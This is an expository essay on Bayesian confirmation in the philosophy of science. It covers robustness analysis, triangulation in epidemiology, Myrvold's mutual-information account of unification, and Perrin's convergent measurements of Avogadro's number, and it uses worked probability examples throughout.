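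Schupbach therefore requires that, given the results so far, the favoured hypothesis would strongly explain a positive result from the new method and some surviving rival would strongly explain a negative one. A positive result then has a probability near 1 on the hypothesis and near 0 on the rival, so it practically eliminates the rival. The rival's credence passes to the remaining hypotheses, in proportion to their existing credences if they all make the result about equally probable. Suppose the molecular hypothesis stands at 30%, vital force at 50% and everything else at 20%. Observing that mineral particles also move would practically eliminate vital force and raise the molecular hypothesis to about 60%. If vital force had stood at only 1%, eliminating it would have raised the molecular hypothesis from 30% to just 30.3%.

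Ruling out one explanation can support a rival even when both could be true. Molecules and a vital force, for example, could both be pushing the pollen. Suppose each has an independent prior credence of 10%, and pollen moves if and only if at least one of them is pushing it. Seeing the pollen move raises the credence in molecular motion to 53%. Ruling out the vital force then raises it to 100%, even though this also rules out the possibility that both were pushing the pollen.

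### An example with three explanations

A laboratory detects a protein in a tissue sample. The protein may be there, the instrument may be giving a false signal, or somebody may have contaminated the sample. Suppose that after this first result our credences in these explanations are 40%, 40% and 20%. Suppose also that a further positive result has a probability of 90% under any explanation that leads us to expect it, and 5% under any other. The table shows the credences after a second positive result, for each test the laboratory might choose.

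| Next test, positive | Likelihood ratio for a real effect | Real effect | Instrument artefact | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same instrument, same sample | 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| New instrument, same sample | 2.7 | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Same instrument, fresh sample | 1.5 | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| New instrument, fresh sample | 18 | 92% | 5% | 3% |

Repeating the test doesn't change the probabilities of the three explanations, because they all lead us to expect the same result. A new instrument helps more than a fresh sample because it tests the leading rival. It also puts the claim at greater risk, since it has a 44% chance of giving a negative result, which would cut the credence in a real effect to 9%.

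Changing the instrument and the sample together gives the most support if the result is positive. But if it is negative, researchers won't know whether the instrument or the sample caused it, so those who expect a negative result may prefer to change one thing at a time.

These results are not independent given that the effect is not real, but they are independent given any one of the three explanations, which is all the calculation requires. Splitting "the hypothesis is false" into the main ways it could be false removes the dependence, if the list is complete.

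### When models agree

Scientists also value agreement among theoretical models. This needs separate treatment, because modellers derive their results from assumptions instead of observing them.

The usual example is the mathematician Vito Volterra's model of predators and prey. Prey multiply at a rate *r* without predators, and predators die at a rate *m* without prey. Two more constants, *a* and *b*, measure how much each meeting reduces the prey population and increases the predator population. The two populations balance when there are *m*/*b* prey and *r*/*a* predators. A poison that kills both at a rate *d* changes these numbers to (*m* + *d*)/*b* and (*r* − *d*)/*a*, which means more prey and fewer predators.

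The model is unrealistic because its prey can't hide. But if we let a fixed number *c* of them hide, the prey balance at *c* + *m*/*b*, and the poison still increases the prey and reduces the predators. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins argued that a result like this, which follows from several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications, does not depend on the simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Hudson rejects this argument, as he does convergence arguments from experiments.

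Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that such models cannot be independent, because Levins requires them to share an assumption. They also called the method a nonempirical form of confirmation, since deriving a result again adds no data. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova added in 2011 that modellers usually vary only some of their false assumptions. Both models above, for example, assume that prey multiply at a constant rate, so their agreement can't show whether a limited food supply would matter.

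Michael Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that robust theorems are confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence. Lehtinen explains how this could happen. Data that support one model may also support the assumption it shares with the others. If agreement among the models shows that a further result depends on that assumption, the data indirectly support that result too. Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, goes further, arguing that agreement among models confirms in exactly the same way as agreement among experiments.

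Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, answer Odenbaugh and Alexandrova with a Bayesian model, using an example from finance. Market prices make large jumps more often than a normal distribution would allow, and turbulent periods cluster together. Standard economic models, in which all traders are alike and have rational expectations, have trouble reproducing these patterns, but two models in which traders differ do. In one, which borrows from physics, traders switch between groups as particles in a fluid switch between states. In the other, which borrows from biology, traders discard unsuccessful trading rules and breed new ones from the best.

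The hypothesis is that differences between traders are necessary for the patterns. Each successful model with differing traders supports it, and a successful model with identical traders would count against it. Even weak support adds up. If every success has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, a value Casini and Landes use for illustration, eight independent successes raise credence in the hypothesis from 20% to 52%.

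The two finance models also share some doubtful assumptions, such as that each trader can hold only one bond and one stock. Casini and Landes prove that agreement can still add support, even if the models share all their background assumptions and differ only in how they represent the differences between traders. Enough successful models can even bring the credence as close to 100% as we like. For this to happen, whether or not the shared assumptions are realistic, the models must be more likely to reproduce the patterns if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The earlier example of a flaw that makes every line of evidence positive violates this condition, and there the likelihood ratio could never exceed 100. Critics can still suspect that a shared assumption produces the patterns by itself, and only a model without that assumption could settle whether it does.

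Schupbach thinks his account covers models as well as experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, denies this for models whose assumptions contradict each other. Suppose two climate models represent clouds in incompatible ways, but both show that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the earth by more than 2 °C. To explain their agreement, the hypothesis must be that the warming would exceed 2 °C and that both models are adequate for showing it. If the treatment of clouds matters, at most one of the models can be adequate, so the hypothesis cannot be true. If it doesn't matter, the models were bound to agree, and no rival hypothesis implied that they would disagree. Harris concludes that a scientist who is unsure whether clouds matter cannot use Schupbach's account either.

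That last step looks mistaken. A scientist who is unsure will give some credence to both models being adequate, and some to the first result being an artefact of how the first model treats clouds. The artefact hypothesis predicts that the second model will disagree, so agreement counts against it.

Harris suggests another reason to value agreement. Suppose exactly one of ten people in a room saw a murder, and the other nine will guess at random among five equally likely suspects. If the first person names a suspect, the credence that this suspect is guilty rises from 20% to 28%. If the first five all name the same suspect, it rises to 60%, and if all ten do, it reaches 100%, because one of them must be the witness. With climate models, nobody can guarantee that one of the group is right. In *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021), Fuller and Schulz defend agreement among models only where their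 idealizations together cover the space of possibilities, and they accept that this condition is not always met.

### Triangulation in epidemiology

Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen count triangulation, which checks a result by different methods, as a kind of robustness analysis. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, often have to rely on methods with known biases. Debbie Lawlor, Kate Tilling and George Davey Smith (2016), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend combining methods whose main biases are unrelated. Agreement between the results is even stronger evidence if the biases would push them in opposite directions, because then the biases cannot explain the agreement.

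Research on cholesterol gives an example. People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and people with more LDL ("bad") cholesterol have more. Either type might affect the heart, or it might only accompany something else that does, such as smoking or lack of exercise. Benjamin Voight and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, tested this with genetic variants that raise one type or the other. People inherit these variants at conception, more or less at random, so later habits and illnesses cannot affect who has them. The table gives the odds ratio for a heart attack per standard deviation of extra cholesterol (1 means no difference), with 95% confidence intervals.

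| Type of cholesterol | Observational studies | Genetic variants |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| LDL | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

LDL passed the test and HDL did not. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the genetic result for HDL is about 25 times more probable if HDL has no effect than if it has the full effect found in the observational studies. A smaller benefit from HDL, such as a 10% reduction in the odds, remains possible.

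Genetic variants can also mislead, because they may affect the heart by some route other than cholesterol. Drug trials do not have this problem, although a drug can have side effects. *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Gregory Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in which nearly 16,000 heart patients received either a placebo or dalcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL by about a third and hardly changes LDL. The drug did not reduce heart attacks and similar events.

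For LDL, observational studies and drug trials are likely to be biased in opposite directions. Unhealthy habits can raise both LDL and the risk of a heart attack, so observational studies may exaggerate LDL's effect. Trials of statins, which lower LDL, tend to understate it because some patients stop taking the drug and some in the comparison group start. Yet the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2010), in *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol*, found that lowering LDL by 1 millimole per litre cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth. Patients stopping or starting statins cannot explain this benefit, since that would have made it look smaller.

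### Rivals nobody has thought of

McCoy describes eliminative reasoning as having two steps, listing the possible explanations and using evidence to exclude them. Either step can go wrong. Careful experiments help with exclusion, but they cannot exclude an explanation missing from the list. According to the talk abstract *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), alternatives that nobody could have foreseen have repeatedly undone influential arguments of this kind.

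The laboratory's calculation assumed that its list of explanations was complete. Suppose that, after the first positive result, we give 5% credence to some explanation nobody has thought of, and that this explanation makes further positive results as probable as a real effect does. Our credences in the other three then fall to 38%, 38% and 19%. A positive result with a new instrument and a fresh sample now raises the credence in a real effect to 82% instead of 92%. No further tests aimed at the instrument or at contamination can raise it above 88%. The 5% is a guess, because nobody knows how many such explanations there are.

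Brown made this mistake himself. After ruling out currents in the water and evaporation, he concluded that the motion belonged to the particles themselves. He had not considered that the water's own molecules might be pushing them, and Einstein's explanation came almost eighty years later.

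## Does a theory gain support by making separate facts bear on one another?

Brown's mineral powders supported the molecular hypothesis by counting against a rival. Two facts can also support a theory together when neither would support it alone. Wayne Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) attributed this kind of support to theories that, if assumed true, make separate facts more informative about one another than they would otherwise be. Myrvold later called this mutual information unification. In common origin unification, a theory traces the facts to one cause or explanatory basis. Many theories do both, so it is easy to credit the common origin with support that comes from the mutual information.

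### Two identical records

Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, separates the two with an example. We receive two records of ten coin tosses, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. There are three hypotheses:

- One coin: somebody tossed a fair coin ten times, and both records report those tosses.
- Two coins: somebody tossed two fair coins ten times each, and each record reports one coin.
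- Matching coins: somebody tossed two fair coins ten times each, and the results happened to be the same.

Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally probable outcomes, so either record alone has a probability of 1 in 1,024 on every hypothesis and favours none of them. Together, the two records favour one coin over two, because on the one-coin hypothesis the second record has to repeat the first. The table adds illustrative credences of 1% for one coin and 99% for two. The 99% includes the credence for matching coins, which are a special case of two coins.

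| Hypothesis | Probability of either record | Probability of both | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 1% | 91.2% |
| Two coins | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 99% | 8.8% |
| Matching coins | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.097% | 8.8% |

The likelihood ratio of one coin against two is 1,024. The records support matching coins as strongly as they support one coin, raising both credences about 91-fold. But matching coins started 1,024 times less credible than two coins, because it adds an improbable coincidence, so this support only brings it level with two coins. Once we know that the records match, "two coins" and "two coins that happened to match" amount to the same claim.

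Only the one-coin hypothesis posits a common origin, yet it and the matching-coins hypothesis receive equal incremental support. Marc Lange and Thomas Blanchard think the common origin should earn some further credit. *Unification and Surprise*, by Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, summarises their objections.

### Splitting the support into parts

To see where the 1,024 comes from, we need a measure of how much two facts tell us about each other. Myrvold uses their mutual information, which on the assumption of a hypothesis *H* is

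I(*E*₁, *E*₂ | *H*) = log₂ [P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *H*) / (P(*E*₁ | *H*) × P(*E*₂ | *H*))]

The measure is in bits. Assuming *H*, it is zero if the facts are independent, positive if each makes the other more probable, and negative if each makes the other less probable. For the two records, it is 10 bits if we assume one coin and zero if we assume two. Myrvold proves that this is the only measure that varies continuously with the probabilities, gives zero for unrelated facts, adds up for independent pieces of information, and assigns *N* bits to certainty about which of 2ᴺ equally probable possibilities is true.

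Rearranging the definition gives the probability of both facts together:

log₂ P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *H*) = log₂ P(*E*₁ | *H*) + log₂ P(*E*₂ | *H*) + I(*E*₁, *E*₂ | *H*)

The same equation holds for not-*H*. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so we get it by subtracting the equation for not-*H* from the equation for *H*. Writing W for the weight, in base 2 so that each bit doubles the odds, we have

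W(*E*₁ and *E*₂) = W(*E*₁) + W(*E*₂) + I(*E*₁, *E*₂ | *H*) − I(*E*₁, *E*₂ | not-*H*)

The joint weight is the sum of the separate weights plus the difference between the two mutual informations. With three or more facts, we add the information the first gives about the second, the information those two together give about the third, and so on. The total doesn't depend on the order of the facts.

### Adding lines and linking facts

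The extra term separates support due to independent lines of evidence from support due to unification. The table applies the formula to two of the doctor's tests, the coin records, two lines of evidence with a 1% chance of a shared flaw, and the detective's clues of blond hair and type A blood. All figures except the likelihood ratio are in bits. For the coin records, the two-coin hypothesis takes the place of not-*H*.

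| Evidence | Separate weights | Mutual information if *H* is true | Mutual information if *H* is false | Joint weight | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two medical tests | 2.32 + 2.32 | 0 | 0 | 4.64 | 25 |
| Two coin records | 0 + 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Two lines, possible shared flaw | 3.05 + 3.05 | 0 | 0.74 | 5.35 | 41 |
| Blond hair and type A blood | 0.58 + 0.58 | −0.85 | 1.32 | −1 | 0.5 |

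The medical tests are conditionally independent, so the extra term is zero and the weights add. Each test supports the diagnosis without the other. The coin records have no separate weight, and all their support comes from the link between them. Convergence of independent lines and unification therefore support a hypothesis in different ways, though a real body of evidence may provide support in both ways.

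A link between facts can also weaken the case for a theory. The possible shared flaw makes the two positive results correlated if the hypothesis is false, which lowers the total support by 0.74 bits. A theory gains support from a link between facts only if the facts are more informative about one another when the theory is true than when it is false.

### Two measures of unification

Myrvold defines two measures of how far a hypothesis unifies a set of facts, and calls them MIU1 and MIU2:

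MIU1 = I(*E*₁, *E*₂ | *H*) − I(*E*₁, *E*₂)

MIU2 = I(*E*₁, *E*₂ | *H*) − I(*E*₁, *E*₂ | not-*H*)

MIU1 compares the link between the facts if *H* is true with the link we would expect before knowing whether *H* is true. MIU2 compares the link if *H* is true with the link if *H* is false. MIU2 is the extra term in the formula for weight, and MIU1 is the extra term in the formula for another measure of support, the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior credence.

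The doctor's tests show why the choice between MIU1 and MIU2 matters. Among all the patients, a positive result on one test makes a positive result on the other slightly more probable, a link of 0.2 bits. Among the sick alone, or the healthy alone, the link disappears. MIU1 is therefore −0.2 and MIU2 is zero. Either test alone multiplies the credence by 4.8, but both together multiply it by about 20, not by 4.8 × 4.8, or 23. MIU1 is negative because of this shortfall, which arises because credence cannot exceed 100%, not because anything is wrong with the tests. MIU2 is therefore the better measure of whether two facts add something as a pair.

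The two measures can have opposite signs. In one of Myrvold's examples, a hypothesis has a prior credence of 50%. One fact has a probability of 70% if the hypothesis is true and 30% if it is false, and for the other fact these figures are reversed. The facts occur together 24% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 26% if it is false. They are unrelated overall but positively linked if the hypothesis is true, so MIU1 is +0.19. They are more closely linked if it is false, so MIU2 is −0.12. Myrvold proves that a positive MIU1 can go with a negative MIU2 only when one fact favours the hypothesis and the other counts against it. He declines to say which is the right measure of unification, since each is suited to a different question.

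### One quantity under several names

The quantity inside the logarithm in mutual information was already part of the theory of evidence in 1921, when Keynes called it the coefficient of dependence and credited it to unpublished work by the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson. Myrvold points out that his own equation for weight is essentially one of Keynes's.

Tomoji Shogenji proposed the same quantity in 1999 as a measure of coherence, or how well a set of statements fits together. *Unification and Confirmation* (Niiniluoto 2016) shows that the facts' joint support for a hypothesis, measured as posterior credence divided by prior, is the product of their separate supports and one more factor. That factor is the coherence of the facts if the hypothesis is true, divided by their coherence without that assumption. The more the hypothesis raises the facts' coherence, the more this factor increases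 its support. Coherence alone does not make evidence good, since witnesses who copied one another agree perfectly.

Timothy McGrew's *Confirmation, Heuristics, and Explanatory Reasoning* (2003) examines unification by comparing two hypotheses that have the same prior credence and give each of two facts, taken singly, the same probability. If the facts are positively linked on one hypothesis and independent on the other, learning both facts makes the hypothesis that links them more credible than its rival. McGrew counts it as the more consilient. His example is what looks like a pair of quasars, very bright and distant objects, with identical spectra. The spectra could be alike by chance, but if the gravity of a massive object has bent the light of a single quasar so that we see it twice, we can predict one spectrum from the other.

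The theorem requires everything except the link to be equal, and it often isn't. A theory that links two facts by 3 bits but gains nothing from either alone has a likelihood ratio of 8. A theory that does not link them but gains a ratio of 4 from each has a combined ratio of 16. Myrvold's formula covers such cases. McGrew stated the result as he did because a scientist may be able to see that a theory links two facts without knowing any of the probabilities.

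Schupbach (2005), in *On a Bayesian Analysis of the Virtue of Unification*, proves that the two accounts rest on the same inequality. He also examines five supposed counterexamples and concludes that they depend on confusing unification with other things. Myrvold's later paper shows the connection by defining a comparative measure, I(*E*₁, *E*₂ | *H*₁) − I(*E*₁, *E*₂ | *H*₂). McGrew's criterion is that this difference be positive, and MIU2 is the case where the rival, *H*₂, is not-*H*₁.

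### Mars and the sun

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that early astronomers could choose between Copernicus and Ptolemy only on grounds of taste. Both systems used more than thirty circles, and Copernicus's predictions were no more accurate. Myrvold replies that the motions of the planets did favour Copernicus, because his system linked facts that were separate in Ptolemy's.

Mars takes 1.88 years to circle the sky relative to the stars. It usually moves in one direction, but every 2.14 years it stops, moves backwards for a while, and then resumes its usual course. In Copernicus's system, Mars only appears to move backwards, because the earth is overtaking it. The earth completes one circuit of the sun a year and Mars completes 1/1.88, or 0.532. The earth therefore gains 0.468 of a circuit a year and laps Mars every 1/0.468 years, or 2.14 years. Anyone who knows how long Mars takes to circle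 the sky can thus calculate how often it appears to move backwards.

In the Ptolemaic system Mars moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a large circle centred near the earth. Mars goes backwards when its backward motion on the epicycle is faster than the forward motion of the epicycle's centre. Nothing in the system connects the two speeds, so we cannot work out the 2.14 years from the 1.88.

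Suppose that, before measuring, we would have given a probability of 1% to an interval of 2.14 years, within observational error. If neither interval alone favours either system, the two together favour the Copernican one by 100 to 1, or 6.6 bits. Jupiter and Saturn show the same connection, so including them would seem to raise the ratio to a million to 1.

It rises less than that, because a Ptolemaic astronomer could add the connection by hand. Ptolemy himself had noticed that for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet always stays parallel to the line from the earth to the sun. Myrvold calls the system with this condition added the strengthened Ptolemaic hypothesis. It links the two intervals as well as Copernicus's system does and gains the same support. But like matching coins, it should have a much lower prior, since nothing else in the system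 would lead us to expect the condition. If we give it a thousandth of the credence in Ptolemaic systems generally, the ratio for all three planets is just under 1,000. Further planets cannot raise it above 1,000, because by then nearly all the remaining Ptolemaic credence belongs to the strengthened version.

Support of 1,000 to 1 did not oblige everyone to accept Copernicus's theory. Ptolemy thought that if the earth turned, it would outrun the clouds, so nobody would ever see one drift east. Given that physics, he had good reason to start with a very low credence in a moving earth. Myrvold argues that he should still have counted the link with the sun in its favour. The link also does not favour Copernicus's theory over that of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth. Tycho's system connects the two intervals in the same way,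 and Ptolemy's objection does not apply to it because its earth stands still.

### When a theory leaves nothing open

Ptolemy and Copernicus both published complete models, with a value for every speed and distance. A complete model that fits gives both of Mars's intervals a probability of 1. Learning one interval then cannot make the other more probable, so the mutual information between them is zero and Copernicus's advantage seems to disappear.

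The Copernican advantage now appears in the priors. A complete Copernican model has to get only one of the two intervals right, because the other follows. If the right value for each interval had a probability of 1%, the correct Copernican model gets a hundredth of the credence in Copernican systems. A complete Ptolemaic model has to get both intervals right, so the correct one gets a ten-thousandth of the credence in Ptolemaic systems. The ratio of the two models' priors is 100 to 1, as before, provided that we started with equal credence in the two kinds of system.

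Whewell's consilience runs into the same difficulty if we take it to mean that one theory entails several classes of facts. Newton's theory entails both Kepler's laws and Galileo's law of falling bodies, so if we assume the theory, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Niiniluoto concludes that there are two legitimate kinds of unification: a theory can link facts that were independent, or it can make linked or unrelated facts independent. A theory can gain support in either way. For example, if two facts are independent and each has a probability of 10% without the theory, a theory that makes both certain has a likelihood ratio of 100 with no extra term.

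Myrvold instead reads Whewell as describing a process in which the scientist first chooses a formula and then determines its coefficients, the numbers that the formula leaves open. Between these two steps, one class of facts can fix a number that another class depends on. Suppose that the sun attracts all the planets with a single force proportional to some power of distance. Newton showed that the power determines whether an orbit keeps its direction in space. If the force weakened as the 2.1th power of distance instead of the square, a nearly circular orbit would rotate by about 19 degrees on every circuit. The planets' orbits barely rotate, so the power must be very close to 2, and Kepler's third law follows. If each planet had its own force, the steadiness of the orbits would not show how their periods compare.

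### An unseen mass

Myrvold's account also explains how a theory can gain support without new observations. *Evidential Reconfiguration as Bayesian Confirmation For Dark Matter* (Allzén, 2026) applies it to two 1974 papers, one by Jeremiah Ostriker, James Peebles and Amos Yahil and one by Jaan Einasto, Ants Kaasik and Enn Saar. Astronomers already knew that the outer parts of spiral galaxies rotate about as fast as the parts further in, although they should rotate more slowly if only the visible matter is pulling on them. They also knew that galaxies in clusters move too fast for the visible matter to hold the clusters together. Different specialists studied the two problems, and few treated them as connected.

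Both papers proposed that a massive halo of unseen matter surrounds each galaxy. The mass of a typical halo then affects both the rotation of galaxies and the total mass of a cluster. Rotation speeds therefore constrain the halos' mass, which constrains how fast galaxies in a cluster should move. The gain in support depends on how tight this constraint is. If the rotation speeds left the halos' mass uncertain by a factor of a thousand, we could infer little from them about clusters.

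Allzén's equation adds MIU1 to the separate weights of evidence, but according to Myrvold's derivation the added term should be MIU2. The conclusion still holds, because both sets of observations favour halos, and in that case a positive MIU1 implies a positive MIU2.

### How a common cause can unify what it screens off

A common cause seems to fit this account badly. Low atmospheric pressure makes a barometer fall and brings storms. Once we know the pressure is low, the barometer reading gives no further information about the storm, so the cause screens off one effect from the other. It is therefore unclear how a hypothesis about such a cause can make its effects more informative about each other.

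Myrvold answers that the pressure on a given day and the hypothesis that pressure affects both the barometer and storms are different assumptions. Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days. The barometer reads low on 80% of those days and 20% of the others. Storms come on 40% of low-pressure days and never on the rest. Someone who accepts all this but does not know today's pressure will assign a storm a probability of 20%. A low barometer reading raises that to 32%, because it makes low pressure more probable.

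A record of 100 days that matches these figures would have a low barometer on 50 days, storms on 20, and both on 16. A rival hypothesis gives the barometer and the storms the same frequencies but no connection. Taken separately, the barometer readings and the storms favour neither hypothesis. Together they favour the common cause by about 117 to 1, entirely because of the extra term. A common-cause hypothesis that predicted a much weaker or stronger correlation would gain less support, or lose support.

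The doctor's tests have the same causal structure, but the hypothesis there is that this patient has the disease, which is like the hypothesis that pressure is low on a particular day. Once we assume the patient has the disease, the test results are probabilistically independent of each other, and their weights of evidence add. To test whether the disease causes both abnormalities, a doctor would need records of many patients, and the evidence would be the correlation between the results.

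### The same evidence in other words

In *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue*, Kit Patrick raises a difficulty for the idea that unification itself supports a theory. He argues that if it does, a theory should unify two logically equivalent bodies of evidence equally well, and that the leading accounts of unification violate this requirement.

The coin records show that unification can depend on how we describe the evidence. We can describe it as the first record and the second record, or as the first record and the fact that the records match. Both descriptions contain the same information. Whatever the first record contains, a match is certain if there is one coin and has a probability of 1 in 1,024 if there are two. In the second description, the match therefore provides 10 bits of support by itself, and the extra term is zero. The total support is the same, but none of it now comes from unification.

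The objection shows that a theory has no fixed amount of unifying power over a body of evidence, because the amount depends on how we describe the evidence. It doesn't affect the likelihood ratio of 1,024. To say how much of the support comes from unification, we need a reason to list the facts one way rather than another. The history of a subject often supplies one. For example, astronomers had measured both of Mars's intervals long before anybody explained why one should determine the other. Myrvold accepts that his measures, which apply to sets of statements, can give different results for two sets with the same joint content.

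## What does it show when different methods give the same number?

In Copernicus's system, one of Mars's two intervals fixed the other, so a measurement could have refuted the system. Many measurements could refute a theory that uses the same constant to account for many phenomena, because the first measurement fixes the constant and any later one could contradict the theory. No measurement could do so if scientists were free to adjust a separate constant for each phenomenon.

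### Two measurements of one quantity

Suppose two methods each produce a reading, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation *s*. The methods measure either the same quantity or two unrelated quantities. Before taking the readings, we consider every value in a range of width *L* equally probable (a flat prior), and *L* is much larger than *s*.

If the quantities are unrelated, each reading has a probability density of 1/*L* wherever it falls, so the pair has a density of 1/*L*². If the methods share one quantity, the first reading still has a density of 1/*L*, but it tells us roughly where the next will fall. The true value is now normally distributed around the first reading, with standard deviation *s*. The second reading adds its own error, so the difference *d* between the readings has a variance of 2*s*², and the second reading has a density of exp(−*d*²/4*s*²) / (2*s*√π).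 Dividing the pair's density on the shared value by its density on unrelated values gives the likelihood ratio:

*L*/(2*s*√π) × exp(−*d*²/4*s*²)

| Range of possible values (*L*) | Exact agreement | Gap of 5*s* | Gap at which the ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100*s* | 28 to 1 for a shared value | 18 to 1 against | 3.7*s* |
| 1,000*s* | 282 to 1 for | 1.8 to 1 against | 4.8*s* |
| 10,000*s* | 2,821 to 1 for | 5.4 to 1 for | 5.6*s* |

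The same gap can count for or against a shared value, depending on *L*. If the readings could have been 10,000*s* apart, unrelated quantities would rarely give readings within 5*s* of each other, so a gap of 5*s* would favour a shared value. Neither reading by itself favours either hypothesis, so all of this support is what Myrvold calls mutual information unification. The support grows quickly with the number of methods that agree. For *L* = 100*s*, a third reading that agrees exactly raises the ratio from 28 to about 920.

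The hypothesis that the two methods measure unrelated quantities is a weak rival, though. Scientists more often worry that both methods measure the same quantity but one has a modest, unnoticed error. If such errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3*s*, exact agreement favours there being no error by only 2.3 to 1, whatever the value of *L*. Agreement can therefore be excellent evidence that two methods measure the same quantity but poor evidence that they measure it accurately.

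### Perrin and Avogadro's number

Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (about 18 grams of water, for example). In 1900 nobody knew its value well, and some scientists still doubted that molecules were a useful idea. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, had also given some wrong numbers. For a gas of smooth hard spheres, the theory put the ratio of two heat capacities at 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1860 that this mismatch "overturns the whole hypothesis".

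Jean Perrin found a way to count molecules with a microscope. Air thins with height because gravity pulls the molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Perrin assumed that a grain suspended in a liquid behaves like a very large molecule, with the same average energy. The grains should then thin out with height in the same way, but over a much shorter distance because they are much heavier. He weighed the grains and counted them at two heights, which let him calculate the average energy of a grain, and so of a molecule. Physicists already knew the energy of a mole of gas, and dividing that by the energy of one molecule gives Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole.

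Avogadro's number can also be calculated from radioactivity, without using grains. *Atoms* (1916), the English translation of Perrin's 1913 book, includes a calculation based on the work of Ernest Rutherford and others. A gram of pure radium emits 34 billion helium atoms a second. Physicists could count these atoms one by one. In a year the gram produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium gas. A mole of gas occupies 22,400 cubic centimetres, so it must contain about 6.2 × 10²³ atoms. The same calculation with polonium gave 6.5 × 10²³.

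Perrin collected thirteen values of Avogadro's number, all between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. The table compares nine of them with the exact value that metrologists fixed in 2019, 6.02214076 × 10²³.

| Phenomenon | Perrin's value (× 10²³) | Difference from the 2019 constant |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 | +3% |
| Height distribution of suspended grains | 6.83 | +13% |
| Diffusion of suspended grains | 6.9 | +15% |
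| Light from a hot black body | 6.4 | +6% |
| Charged spheres in a gas | 6.8 | +13% |
| Radioactivity: electric charge produced | 6.25 | +4% |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 6.4 | +6% |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 7.1 | +18% |
| Radioactivity: energy radiated | 6.0 | −0.4% |

Suppose that each method had an error of about 10%, and that without a shared quantity its result could have fallen anywhere within a factor of ten, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The thirteen values then favour one shared number over thirteen unrelated numbers by more than 6 billion to 1. This assumes independent errors, but some of Perrin's methods shared a source of error. He studied the height distribution and random displacements of the same grains, and underestimating their radius would make both resulting values too high. Even if we count all the methods based on Brownian motion as one, the ratio is still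 more than 10 million to 1.

These ratios support the claim that the methods measure one number, but Perrin saw that they leave open whether it counts real molecules. Thirteen equations contain Avogadro's number, and eliminating it leaves twelve that relate only things we can observe. With one of these, we can calculate how fast tiny spheres diffuse in water from the brightness of the yellow light coming out of an iron furnace. Someone could accept all twelve equations and deny that molecules exist, and the evidence would be as probable on that view as on Perrin's. The two views would differ in their priors, as with the hypothesis of two coins that happened to match, because without molecules there is little reason to expect light from a furnace to be related to the diffusion of spheres in water.

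### What convinced the doubters?

Perrin concluded that the agreement gave the real existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". He also reported that opponents of the atomic theory had given up one after another. Philosophers still dispute what changed the opponents' minds.

Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, describes rival readings of Perrin's argument. Wesley Salmon took Perrin to be making a common-cause argument, that the experiments agree because they all depend on the same molecules. Robert Hudson, who rejects convergence arguments in general, thinks Perrin relied on one very good method, the height distribution of the grains, and used it to check the others. Hudson's reading has some support, since Perrin believed this method could be made as precise as he liked.

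But the method needed assumptions that nobody had tested on such small objects, such as that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule and that the usual formula for the drag on a falling sphere still holds for microscopic grains. Coko argues that no single experiment could establish both Perrin's number and the assumptions behind it, but that agreement with methods that relied on different assumptions could, because errors in all of them would be unlikely to produce the same value. Perrin also pointed out that most of the other researchers had worked at the same time as him, without knowing one another's results, so they could not have adjusted their numbers to agree.

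George Smith and Raghav Seth, in *Brownian Motion and Molecular Reality* (2020), are more doubtful about Perrin's access to molecules. They stress that his values rest on the assumption about the grains' energy, and that other methods gave lower numbers. Perrin's table shows some of this difference, with 6.83 and 6.9 from the grains and 6.4 from black-body light. Smith and Seth think his lasting contribution was the practice of measuring an inaccessible quantity through theory and then checking that different methods agree.

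van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, denies that the real existence of molecules was the main issue. In his view, a good theory has to meet two demands. Scientists must be able to determine the value of each important quantity from measurements, with the theory's help, and different ways of doing so must agree. The kinetic theory had long failed these demands. In the 1830s, after measurements of the density of mercury and sulphur vapours had given inconsistent atomic weights, the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas wrote that he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. Philosophers have often taken this as a refusal to believe in anything invisible. van Fraassen points out that just before it Dumas had said that what chemists call atoms are really groups of molecules. He was complaining about the failure to get consistent numbers, and Perrin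 finally supplied them.

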